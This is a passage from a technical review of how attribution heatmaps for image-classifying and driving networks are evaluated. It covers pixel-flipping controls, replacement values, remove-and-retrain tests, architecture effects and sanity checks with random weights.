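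The calculation assumes that the disturbance is equally strong, on average, whether or not the heatmap belongs to the image. This is doubtful for gradient maps, which rank pixels by how strongly the output responds to them and so may pick out the places where the network is especially sensitive to changes in this particular image. A heatmap from another image would miss those places, and the control would underestimate the disturbance. Brocki and Chung don't expect image-specific effects like those an adversarial search produces, but they did not test this.

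The result also applies to gentle replacements such as blurring. They point out that a slight blur creates almost no artifacts but removes little information, while a stronger one removes more and is more likely to disturb the network. An isolated white pixel is close to the worst combination, because it removes almost no information and adds a sharp dot. The low limits in the table are therefore no reason to trust single-pixel flips.

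A year later, Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, took a different approach and trained networks to tolerate the test. They set random pixels and small squares to zero in half of the training batches, then deleted pixels in the same way during evaluation. They recorded logits and scored each heatmap by the area between the lowest-first and highest-first curves, so a larger area is better. These are the results for a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of food:

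| Heatmap | Ordinary training | Training with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, no signs | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Plain gradients, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the new training, the signed maps, most of which had scored poorly, did much better than the best unsigned map. The lowest-first curves suggest why. The lowest-ranked pixels in a signed map are evidence against the class, so deleting them should raise the logit. In the network with the new training, the logit did rise at first. In the ordinary network it fell immediately, presumably because the disturbance outweighed this benefit. The disturbance had therefore reversed the apparent effect of some pixels, as well as adding noise to the comparison.

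Alternatively, the training may have produced a network whose gradients are easier to interpret. Both explanations may be true, since retraining changes the network and its heatmaps. The experiment shows that signed maps can predict the effects of deletion very well in a tolerant network, but not that they were right about the ordinary network.

The signs also changed rapidly from pixel to pixel, and earlier researchers had often dismissed such changes as a fault in the maps. In a photograph of beef tartare, deleting the strongly negative pixels raised the logit and deleting the strongly positive ones lowered it, as their signs in the map implied. This is good evidence for the defender's point that a network can really depend on pixels in a way that makes no sense to a person.

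The training reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on the food photographs and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. Brocki and Chung also note that training with random deletions should protect only against random changes, not adversarial ones. Even then, tolerance of one kind of random change doesn't necessarily extend to another. When they used an older training method that blanks out a rectangle, the logits still fell immediately in the lowest-first test.

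### Controls for a flip

The simplest control is to make equal-sized changes at random places in the same frame. In the invented network above, these changes lower the score by 0.50. Subtracting that from the wall's 0.51 leaves 0.01, the true contribution of the missing wall pixel. An occlusion map made by strict flipping doesn't provide this control, even though it covers every position, because the changes differ in size. Strict flipping changes a value of 128 by 128 and a value of 0 by 255. If the output responds in proportion to the change, very dark and very bright pixels get about twice the score of mid-grey ones, or four times the score once the differences are squared. The foot of a dark wall could stand out for this reason alone. A fair comparison uses the same numerical change everywhere, at places with similar brightness and contrast.

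A comparison with changes at random places can still mislead. Suppose the network reacts to white dots only when they are next to the wall. Changes elsewhere would then have no effect, so the wall would stand out clearly, even though nearly all of the wall's score would come from the dots.

Trying several replacement values would show whether the decision depends on the wall or the white dot. If it depends on the wall, any value that hides the wall should weaken the decision. If only white has an effect, the white dot is the more likely cause. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the network's output rises by 0.01 for each extra grey level. Replacing the pixel's value with 255 raises the output by 1.55, and replacing it with 0 lowers the output by 1.00. A squared map would hide this difference in direction. Such a network is responding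 to brightness at that point, which may or may not be related to the wall.

Another control uses changes too weak to hide the content. Someone could lighten the wall in steps, starting with a change that leaves its edge obvious. If the output shifts sharply while the wall is still easy to see, that suggests the network is fragile. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because the network may use the wall's contrast as evidence, and its confidence would then fall as the contrast fades.

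To judge the size of a flip's effect, the experimenter can add weak random noise to the whole frame, say a hundred times, and record how much the decision margin varies. If noise typically moves the margin by 0.3 and a flip moves it by 0.2, the flip's effect is unremarkable. The experimenter can also repeat the flip in every noisy copy. An effect that keeps the same sign and a similar size does not depend on one exact set of pixel values. However, the invented network's reaction to white dots would be just as repeatable, so this control tests whether an effect is stable, not whether the network uses the information in the flipped pixels.

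Another useful comparison is with networks trained to tolerate noise. If a region stops mattering after such training and the network performs just as well, the task didn't require that region, though the original network may still have used it. The training also has to match the test. The rover's networks were trained on noisy copies of their frames, with noise that averaged about a third of the full pixel range, but Brocki and Chung's result with rectangles shows why this doesn't guarantee that they tolerated isolated flips.

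Testing a second network of a different type can also help. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that a single adversarial change is unlikely to fool both a transformer and a convolutional network. So a flip that affects only one of them is more suspect than one that affects both, although it can also affect only one because the two networks use different information to solve the same task.

A flip is good evidence that the network uses task information if its effect is larger than the effect of matched changes elsewhere, keeps its direction across replacement values, and appears only when the content is hidden. Few single pixels are likely to meet all three conditions, because each contains so little of the information. In the invented network, a wall pixel's real contribution was 0.01, which even weak noise could mask. Hiding the whole wall would remove a contribution of 1.00, but a patch that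 large can make the image unnatural in other ways.

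## Replacement values and unnatural images

An experimenter who hides the whole track wall has to put something else in its place, because a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel. Whatever fills the gap is new input, even if it is black. A black square has sharp edges and a uniform dark interior, and a network may have learned to treat either as evidence of something, such as a screen or an open doorway.

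### Six ways to fill a gap

Bach's group cautioned in 2015 that the effect of a replacement also depends on what it covers. Suppose a photograph shows a red flower beside a grey road, and we cover part of each with the same mid-grey. The flower loses its colour and outline, but the road looks almost the same. The road would therefore score close to zero even if the network relied on it heavily.

To compare the common replacements, say that the flower's pixels have red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 60, and that the road's are pure greys between 120 and 135:

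| Replacement | Over the flower | Over the road |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite extreme | Turns it bright cyan | Turns it into black and white specks |
| Black | Hides it and leaves a dark hole | Hides it and leaves a dark hole |
| Mean colour (here a mid-grey) | Hides it and leaves a grey patch | Changes almost nothing |
| Noise | Hides it and adds sharp coloured specks | Hides it and adds sharp coloured specks |
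| Blur | Leaves a reddish smear | Removes the grain and little else |
| Generated content | May paint leaves, or another flower | Probably paints more road |

Of the six replacements, setting each value to its opposite extreme alters the image most. It turns 127 into 255 and 128 into 0, which is why a nearly uniform road breaks up into specks. Using the mean colour alters the image less but leads to underestimating the importance of regions that were already close to the mean.

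Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, distinguish replacements that ignore the rest of the picture from those that take it into account. Let $x_S$ be the part of the image that stays and $z$ the filling, drawn from some distribution $q$. The network's output without the missing part is then the average over possible fillings:

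$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[f(x_S, z)\big]$$

A marginal replacement draws $z$ independently of $x_S$, for example by copying the same area from a random training image. A conditional replacement draws $z$ from values that are plausible given $x_S$.

Image generators have made conditional replacements much more realistic. *IBO* (2024) fills hidden regions in microscope images of tissue with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. But a good generator may restore what the experimenter removed. If half the flower is still visible, the generator may well paint the other half, and the network's output will barely change. As with the sampled patches of Zintgraf's group, the score then measures what the region adds to its surroundings. In a rover frame, the generator would probably continue the wall across the gap, so the wall would seem not to affect the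 network's decision.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

An image with many pixels replaced is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, so the ordinary network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

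*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes random masks in its comparison of attribution methods. It attributes the falling scores partly to lost information and partly to the isolated pixels that deletion leaves behind.

The errors can also follow a pattern, because a network may treat the covered regions as evidence for a particular class. This is called missingness bias. In an example from Blücher and colleagues, covering more and more of a picture of a dog shifts the network's prediction towards "checkerboard". Some of the fall in the "dog" score then comes from what the patches look like. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) finds that this bias makes it harder to work out why a network makes mistakes.

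Using natural pixels doesn't solve the problem. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps with pieces of random training images, the network's confidence in the original class fell steeply. Each piece was natural by itself but didn't fit with what was left of the original image.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They made a heatmap for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour. They then trained new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. They trained five networks for each setting to allow for chance differences in training. If the heatmaps correctly rank the important pixels highest, replacing those pixels removes the important information, so even networks trained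 on altered images should do badly.

These are the results for photographs of 101 kinds of food, on which networks trained with complete images reached 84.5%:

| Ranking of the removed 90% | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% |
| Plain gradients | 78.4% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% |
| Random order | 68.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% |

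All versions of SmoothGrad here start from plain gradients. VarGrad scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ordering, and removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly affected accuracy.

The signs of the scores are probably part of the reason, because the deletion leaves the most strongly negative pixels in place, and these may also lie on the object. Squaring the scores moves these pixels to the top of the ranking, and Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone made the basic heatmaps slightly better than random order. They could not explain why squaring the noisy maps before averaging them gave a much larger gain.

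The drawback of retraining is that the heatmaps describe one network and the test measures others. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore argues that ROAR is more an indicator of whether an attribution method finds the key features of a dataset. Suppose a rover's network steers by the left wall, and a heatmap correctly ranks that wall first. If we remove the left wall from every frame and retrain, the new network can learn to steer by the right wall. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct heatmap scores poorly.

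Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, either the original network didn't use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. They expect redundancy to show up as a sudden fall once the last copy is removed, which is one reason for testing several amounts of deletion. This would reveal that the walls are redundant, but the heatmap would still score badly. It ranked the right wall low because the original network didn't use it, so accuracy would stay high until very late in the deletion.

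Their test on artificial data shows the same difference between a network and its dataset. Each example had 16 inputs, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depended only on whether the signal $z$ was positive. Only the first four of the 16 inputs contained the signal, because the fixed list $a$ was zero everywhere else. All 16 contained a shared disturbance $\eta$, in amounts given by the fixed list $d$, and a little independent noise $\epsilon$.

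Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and first removed the twelve inputs that carried no signal, which they treated as the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve were removed. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the correct result. However, a linear model fitted to all 16 inputs will generally use the twelve to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore depended on them, even though a retrained model could be just as accurate without them. ROAR is useful for deciding which part of the camera frame to keep in a new rover, but it could mislead someone investigating why a particular rover hit the wall.

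### What the shape of a hole reveals

Retraining can also let the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example where the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it. But the grey hole left behind shows where the object was, so a retrained network can be right every time without seeing the object.

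They analyse this leakage using mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels when we already know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would still add after we had seen the filled image.

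In the left–right example, the mask contains one bit of information about the class, and the remaining pixels add nothing. If the hole is visibly grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The retrained network would then have to guess, which is the correct result.

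To see whether real masks leak this much, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without pixel values. Masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A small second network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the mean colour. The shapes of SmoothGrad's masks may therefore explain much of its poor performance under ROAR.

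Their remedy is to make the filling hard to detect. Noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add up to 1. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the computer solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averages. On the grey road, this produces something very like the original. If the whole flower is missing, it spreads the surrounding colours smoothly across the gap.

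Rong and colleagues compared integrated gradients with three variants by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and retraining the network. The SmoothGrad variant came last of the four when they filled the deleted pixels with the mean colour, but first when they used noisy linear imputation.

They then ranked eight attribution methods under different procedures and measured how well the rankings agreed, using the Spearman rank correlation:

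| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining made so little difference with the new filling that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. The resulting deletion test, ROAD, is the one Vandersmissen and Oramas later compared with insertion. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

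The agreement is encouraging, but the eight methods were all versions of either integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients. Two tests can also agree because they have the same bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's heatmaps was enough to bring its ROAR result level with those of two methods that had done better. As with the maps that Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred, such a gain doesn't show that a heatmap has become more faithful.

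### Training with parts of the input missing

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) questions the usual argument against unfamiliar inputs. If we replace part of an input and a trained network's confidence drops, we know the replacement caused the drop, because we changed nothing else. A network trained on such inputs might respond differently, but it would be a different network.

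They think the real problem is that the explanation depends on things people don't expect it to. Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a label, the experimenter replaces the word with a special "mask" symbol and subtracts the new output from the old one. But the symbol never appeared in the training examples for this task, so the network had no chance to learn a sensible output for it.

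Suppose the network gives "great" a score of 0.95 and the mask symbol a score of 0.90. The word then gets an importance of 0.05. If another training run with different random starting weights still gives "great" 0.95 but gives the symbol 0.10, the word's importance is 0.85, even though both networks may have learned the same thing about it. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect them to show what the network learned from its data.

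Their solution is to include incomplete inputs in the training. For every example in a batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Keeping the label even when the decisive words are gone teaches the network to estimate the probability of each label from the words that remain. If 70% of the reviews reduced to "the film was" are positive, the best output for that fragment is a 0.7 probability of "positive".

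Across six text datasets, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the networks much less sensitive to missing words. Brocki and Chung apply the same idea to images by training with deleted pixels. Unlike ROAR, the method uses the same network for the heatmap and the test, and it works for a single input. But the explanations may not apply to a network trained in the ordinary way, such as one already steering a rover.

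Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee removing all influence of the random starting weights. The deletions used in training are also random, whereas deleting pixels according to a heatmap may remove one compact region, and the resulting image could still be unlike those used in training.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

With a vision transformer, the experimenter can remove part of an image without filling the gap. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its attention layers can combine any number of these lists. The experimenter can therefore leave out the patches that show the flower and run the network on the rest. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* concludes that transformers can avoid missingness bias in this way and are more reliable to debug in practice.

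The method can remove only whole patches, so it can't test single pixels. An incomplete set of patches may also be unfamiliar to a network that always received the full set in training. Because the remaining patches keep their positions, the network may still detect the shape of the gap.

Blücher and colleagues compared leaving patches out with filling them in using a diffusion model. As more of the image was removed, the transformer's confidence in the original class fell in much the same way under both methods, and its internal activations were similar too. This surprised them because the two methods have so little in common. The similarity is good evidence that neither result comes mainly from one method's artifacts. However, only the diffusion model also works for convolutional networks like those on the rover.

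### How the replacement changes the ranking

To compare replacements, Blücher and colleagues hide patches in random order and record how the probability of the original class changes. The area under the resulting curve is their R-OMS score (reference out-of-model-scope), and they take a high score as a sign that the network can still use the remaining image reliably. The choice of replacement affected the score most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

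Blücher and colleagues found that human judgement was a poor guide to which replacements would disturb a network. They tested two ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. Grey patches badly disrupted the standard one, while the other stayed confident even when grey covered much of the picture. They think the second network learned to ignore uniform patches from its more elaborate training on altered images.

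However, a high R-OMS score can also mean that a replacement has failed to remove much. Leaving every image untouched would give the highest possible score if the network was fully confident to begin with. A generator that repaints the missing half of a flower can also score high because it restores what was removed. The score can identify replacements that disrupt the network, but it can't show that a replacement has hidden the right information.

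The group then tested how much the replacement affects comparisons of attribution methods. They combined five fillings, four numbers of patches and the two ResNets into 40 versions of ranked deletion, and ran each on 100 ImageNet photographs. Deleting the highest-ranked patches first gave 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and deleting the lowest-ranked first gave 23. For three well-known methods, two of the fillings gave these orders from best to worst:

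| Filling | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, plain gradients | LRP, plain gradients, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, plain gradients, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, plain gradients |

Integrated gradients move between first and last place in both tests when the filling changes.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the result for random order, which is the R-OMS score itself. Call it $R$. If the replacement is harsh and $R$ is only 0.2, the score collapses whatever the order. A perfect heatmap can then improve on random order by at most 0.2 when the highest-ranked patches go first, but by up to 0.8 when the lowest-ranked go first. With a gentle replacement and an $R$ of 0.8, the limits are the other way round. Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

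$$(R - A_{\text{high}}) + (A_{\text{low}} - R) = A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{high}}$$

where $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the areas under the two deletion curves. The result is the area between the curves, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. It reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score over the 40 set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate improvements.

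This improvement needs only a second deletion curve. It makes the rankings more consistent but doesn't show that they are right, because any bias common to all 40 set-ups would remain. A heatmap can also score higher if it was made with the same replacement method as the test. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values calculated with that filling scored 0.47, while those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40. Even without that advantage, Shapley values beat LRP, which scored 0.35.

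Some recent work deals with the problem by repeating the test. *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet been through peer review, introduces an attribution method for VMamba, a type of vision network that scans an image in four directions and carries information along each scan. It compares the method with an older one, MambaLRP, on 1,000 photographs that played no part in tuning either method. The score is again the area between the two deletion curves, here measured in logits. The main test, chosen in advance, used the mean colour, and the second used blur. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the new method's lead:

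| Network | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T (smaller) | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.118 |
| VMamba-B (larger) | 0.03 to 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

By the criteria set in advance, the new method was superior on both networks with the mean colour as the replacement. With blur, it was only no worse on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger one. *MambaLIFT* therefore says that the advantage depends on the replacement. Tuning may have contributed to this difference, since both methods used the settings that scored best with the mean colour on a separate set of photographs.

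The same study shows that replacement values affect heatmaps as well as the tests of them. The new method explains the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for a reference image, so it also needs a replacement for missing content. Changing the reference from the mean colour to black changed the average logit difference only from 8.94 to 8.93. But the rank correlation between the two sets of heatmaps was only 0.11, so the choice of reference largely changed which pixels seemed important.

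## How architecture shapes the map

A network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, can make some pixels stand out even before training. This affects two conclusions that people draw from pixel-flipping. The first is that a network depends more on particular pixels if flips change its action more often. In the driving study, no flip changed the action of the fully connected network or the LSTM, but flips changed AlexNet's action hundreds of times per frame. Teti and colleagues suggested that this was because convolutional networks detect local patterns. The second conclusion is that a network attends selectively if the bright pixels on its map lie in one small area.

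### One flipped value in the first layer

A simple calculation illustrates how much the architecture alone could matter. Suppose the weights into a first-layer unit are random, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the unit's number of inputs. Training often starts from such weights because they keep the weighted sum of the inputs at about the same size however many inputs there are. With these weights, changing one input by $\delta$ typically changes the sum by $\delta/\sqrt{n}$.

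A unit with a 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 inputs, and a unit in the rover's fully connected network has 124,800. The same change therefore moves the convolutional unit

$$\sqrt{\frac{124{,}800}{27}} \approx 68$$

times as much. But the calculation leaves out how many units the change reaches. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and we ignore the borders, the full comparison for a change of 1 is:

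| | 3 × 3 filters | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per unit | 27 | 124,800 |
| Typical change in an affected unit | 0.19 | 0.0028 |
| Units affected | 9 in every 41,600 | All |
| Squared change as a share of the layer's total squared signal | 1/124,800 | 1/124,800 |

The last row assumes that the inputs have an average square of 1. It shows that the total disturbance is the same relative to the signal, but the convolutional layer concentrates it in a few units. Later layers may pass on these large changes or dilute them.

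In the driving study, the squared output error of the two-layer convolutional network was about 98 times that of the fully connected one, which suggests that neither row alone explains the difference between the networks. The ratio would be about 4,600 if the factor of 68 carried through to the output, and 1 if only the last row mattered.

The calculation also leaves out training, which can give a fully connected network large weights on a few pixels. The starting variance may also not have been $1/n$. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, a fully connected unit's total would typically have a magnitude of about 7. These units used the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost flat at 7, so a flip would still have little effect.

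A network can therefore rely heavily on the track wall even when no single-pixel flip changes its action. If all 124,800 values contribute equally to a fully connected unit, removing one pixel's three values lowers the unit's total by 0.0024%, while removing a tenth of the frame lowers it by 10%. To compare networks, the experimenter could flip a patch of pixels and enlarge it until the action changes in half of the frames. A network that never responds to single flips may respond to a patch over the wall but not to an equally large one over the floor.

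### Filters, pooling and borders

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines a unit's projective field as the set of units it feeds into. Pixels also have projective fields, which can differ in size within one image.

In its usual form, AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 filters that move four pixels at a time. Along a row, three of every four pixels fall under three filter positions, and the fourth falls under two. The same is true along a column, so the filters cover each interior pixel 4, 6 or 9 times (2 × 2, 2 × 3 or 3 × 3), in a pattern that repeats every four pixels. These three groups make up 1/16, 6/16 and 9/16 of the interior pixels, respectively.

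If the weights are random and independent, the average squared change in the layer is proportional to the number of times the pixel is covered. A pixel covered nine times therefore scores 2.25 times as high as one covered four times, even in a uniform image. Training may strengthen or weaken this grid. A map that samples only every fourth pixel doesn't show the grid, because all the sampled pixels are covered equally often.

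Max pooling can also make a map patchy. Suppose a 2 × 2 block contains filter outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so that pooling passes on 0.9. Changing 0.4 to 0 or 0.8 has no effect. Changing it to 2 raises the pooled value to 2, while changing 0.9 to 0 lowers the pooled value only to 0.4. Pooling can therefore pass on a strong new response in full but reduce the effect of losing an old one, so a flip that creates a bright dot may have a large effect even if the pixel it replaced contributed nothing.

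Most of the rover's max-pooling networks used overlapping 3 × 3 blocks that moved two steps at a time. Away from the borders, each filter output falls in one, two or four of these blocks, which adds another repeating pattern.

Filters also cover pixels near the image border fewer times. With one row of padding (blank pixels added around the image), a 3 × 3 filter covers an interior pixel nine times, an edge pixel six times and a corner pixel four times. Without padding, it covers the corner pixel only once. This lower coverage may make a map fade towards the edges, whatever the scene contains.

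In the driving study, the training procedure may have had a similar effect. Teti's group padded each frame by 30 pixels and cropped a random piece. The piece must have been the original size, because the fully connected network always took 124,800 values. If the padding was on every side and all positions were equally likely, a corner pixel stayed in view only about a quarter of the time, while a pixel at least 30 pixels from every edge always stayed in view. The networks thus had less opportunity to learn from the corners.

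### Effective receptive fields

Pixels within a unit's receptive field do not all influence it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region whose influence is not negligible. (The terms vary: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* uses "effective receptive field" for everything that could possibly influence the unit.)

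The difference comes from the number of paths between a pixel and the unit. Take two layers of filters in one dimension, each three inputs wide. The five input pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the unit in the middle. In two dimensions we multiply the counts, so the central pixel has nine paths and each corner has one. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with equal weights, moving one pixel at a time, the side of the full field and the standard deviation of the bell curve are

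$$\text{side} = n(k-1)+1, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the influence of those pixels has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence in each direction comes from the middle 15. Luo's group show that the same pattern holds for the average squared influence when the weights are random. The effective field, where most of the influence is concentrated, grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows linearly, so deeper networks use a smaller fraction of the full field.

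Training can change the size of the effective field. In a network that labelled street scenes, the full field was 505 × 505 pixels. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after, which is only about 7% of the full area. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), which uses a convolutional network to estimate radar images from satellite data, notes that the effective field therefore can't be calculated from the architecture alone.

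These results help explain the size of bright patches on a map, though Luo and colleagues measured gradients rather than the effects of flips. If a decision depends on one late unit, the map will show a rounded patch centred on that unit's field, even if the useful object is a long thin wall. Luo and colleagues also found that skipping pixels between filter positions widens the effective field. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, make the field smaller. Two networks that rely on the same piece of wall could therefore produce patches of different sizes.

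The bell curve describes one unit's receptive field, and a convolutional layer has units centred all over the image, so the curve doesn't explain why a patch lies in the middle. If a network averages all the units, most pixels are near the centre of some unit's field. A concentration in the middle then needs another explanation, such as image borders, training images with central objects, or the network's actual use of that region.

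### Reading order and patches

The rover's LSTM read each frame from top to bottom, so information from the first row had to survive 129 further updates. If its state kept 95% of that information at each step, only 0.13% would remain at the end, compared with 27% if it kept 99%. The LSTM may learn to keep more, but a map that gets brighter towards the bottom could reflect the reading order as well as the scene.

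The number of first-layer inputs alone also doesn't predict the LSTM's output error. Each gate took 960 values from the current row and 500 from the previous state. If variance is $1/n$, one changed value would move a gate's total about nine times as much as a fully connected unit's, or 85 times when squared. The LSTM's output error was only about 2.4 times that of the fully connected network, so something later in the network, possibly forgetting between rows, must have reduced the effect.

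Reading order is harder to trace in VMamba because a patch that comes late in one of its four scans comes early in another. *MambaLIFT* splits its attribution scores among the four scan directions, but warns that these shares do not estimate the effect of an intervention such as disabling a scan.

Vision transformers divide the image into a different grid, commonly of 16 × 16 pixel patches. A black square of that size can cover exactly one patch and leave its neighbours intact. If the square is moved eight pixels down and to the right, it covers a quarter of each of four patches. The two placements cover the same area but may affect the network very differently. An occlusion map made with a small stride can therefore contain a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

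### Comparing the map with one from random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a control for effects like these. They make a heatmap with the trained network, replace its weights with random numbers, and make another heatmap for the same image. If the two are very similar, the attribution method reveals little about what the network has learned.

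For Inception-V3, they replaced the trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, beginning at the output. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird in one photograph after several stages. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they were kept. Squared maps like the driving study's also discard the signs, which may hide most of the difference between a trained network and a random one.

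An untrained network can produce a meaningful-looking map. In a small example, Adebayo and colleagues apply one 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, set negative outputs to zero and add up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding filter outputs are positive. In a uniform area, all nine are alike, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of positive outputs changes, so the edge appears on the map.

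Flipping a pixel alters the same nine outputs, whose values depend on the 5 × 5 block around it. Equal flips therefore have the same effect throughout a uniform area, but their effects vary near an edge. The foot of the track wall is an edge, so it could stand out on the map even if the network has never learned to steer.

The experimenter should repeat pixel-flipping on the same frames with perhaps ten sets of random weights. A random network's softmax outputs may be nearly equal, so recording logits and comparing pixel ranks is better than comparing raw output errors. Any grid or border effect in the average of the resulting maps probably comes from the architecture. An effect missing from that average could still come from the architecture, because training can change how its parts behave.

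A stricter control trains the same architecture on shuffled labels. Adebayo's group did this until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right, although they could only guess on new images. Such a network has realistic trained weights but has learned nothing about how images really relate to labels. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. For the rover, the equivalent is to shuffle the human drivers' actions between frames and retrain. The network would have to memorise individual frames, though, which might make it unusually responsive to small details.

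*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weight test to a transformer designed to give each patch its own contribution, and reports that the maps change considerably once all the blocks have random weights. The image and architecture therefore don't entirely determine the map, but the trained model's map could still be wrong about which patches matter.

### Moving the relevant region

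A match with the random map is also ambiguous. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond mainly to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network may highlight it because it determines the class. The maps would then be similar even if the attribution method were sensitive to the network.

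They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses to test it. They therefore compare maps across several tasks that could include the same image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random network. The last factor is the probability that the image came from task $t$.

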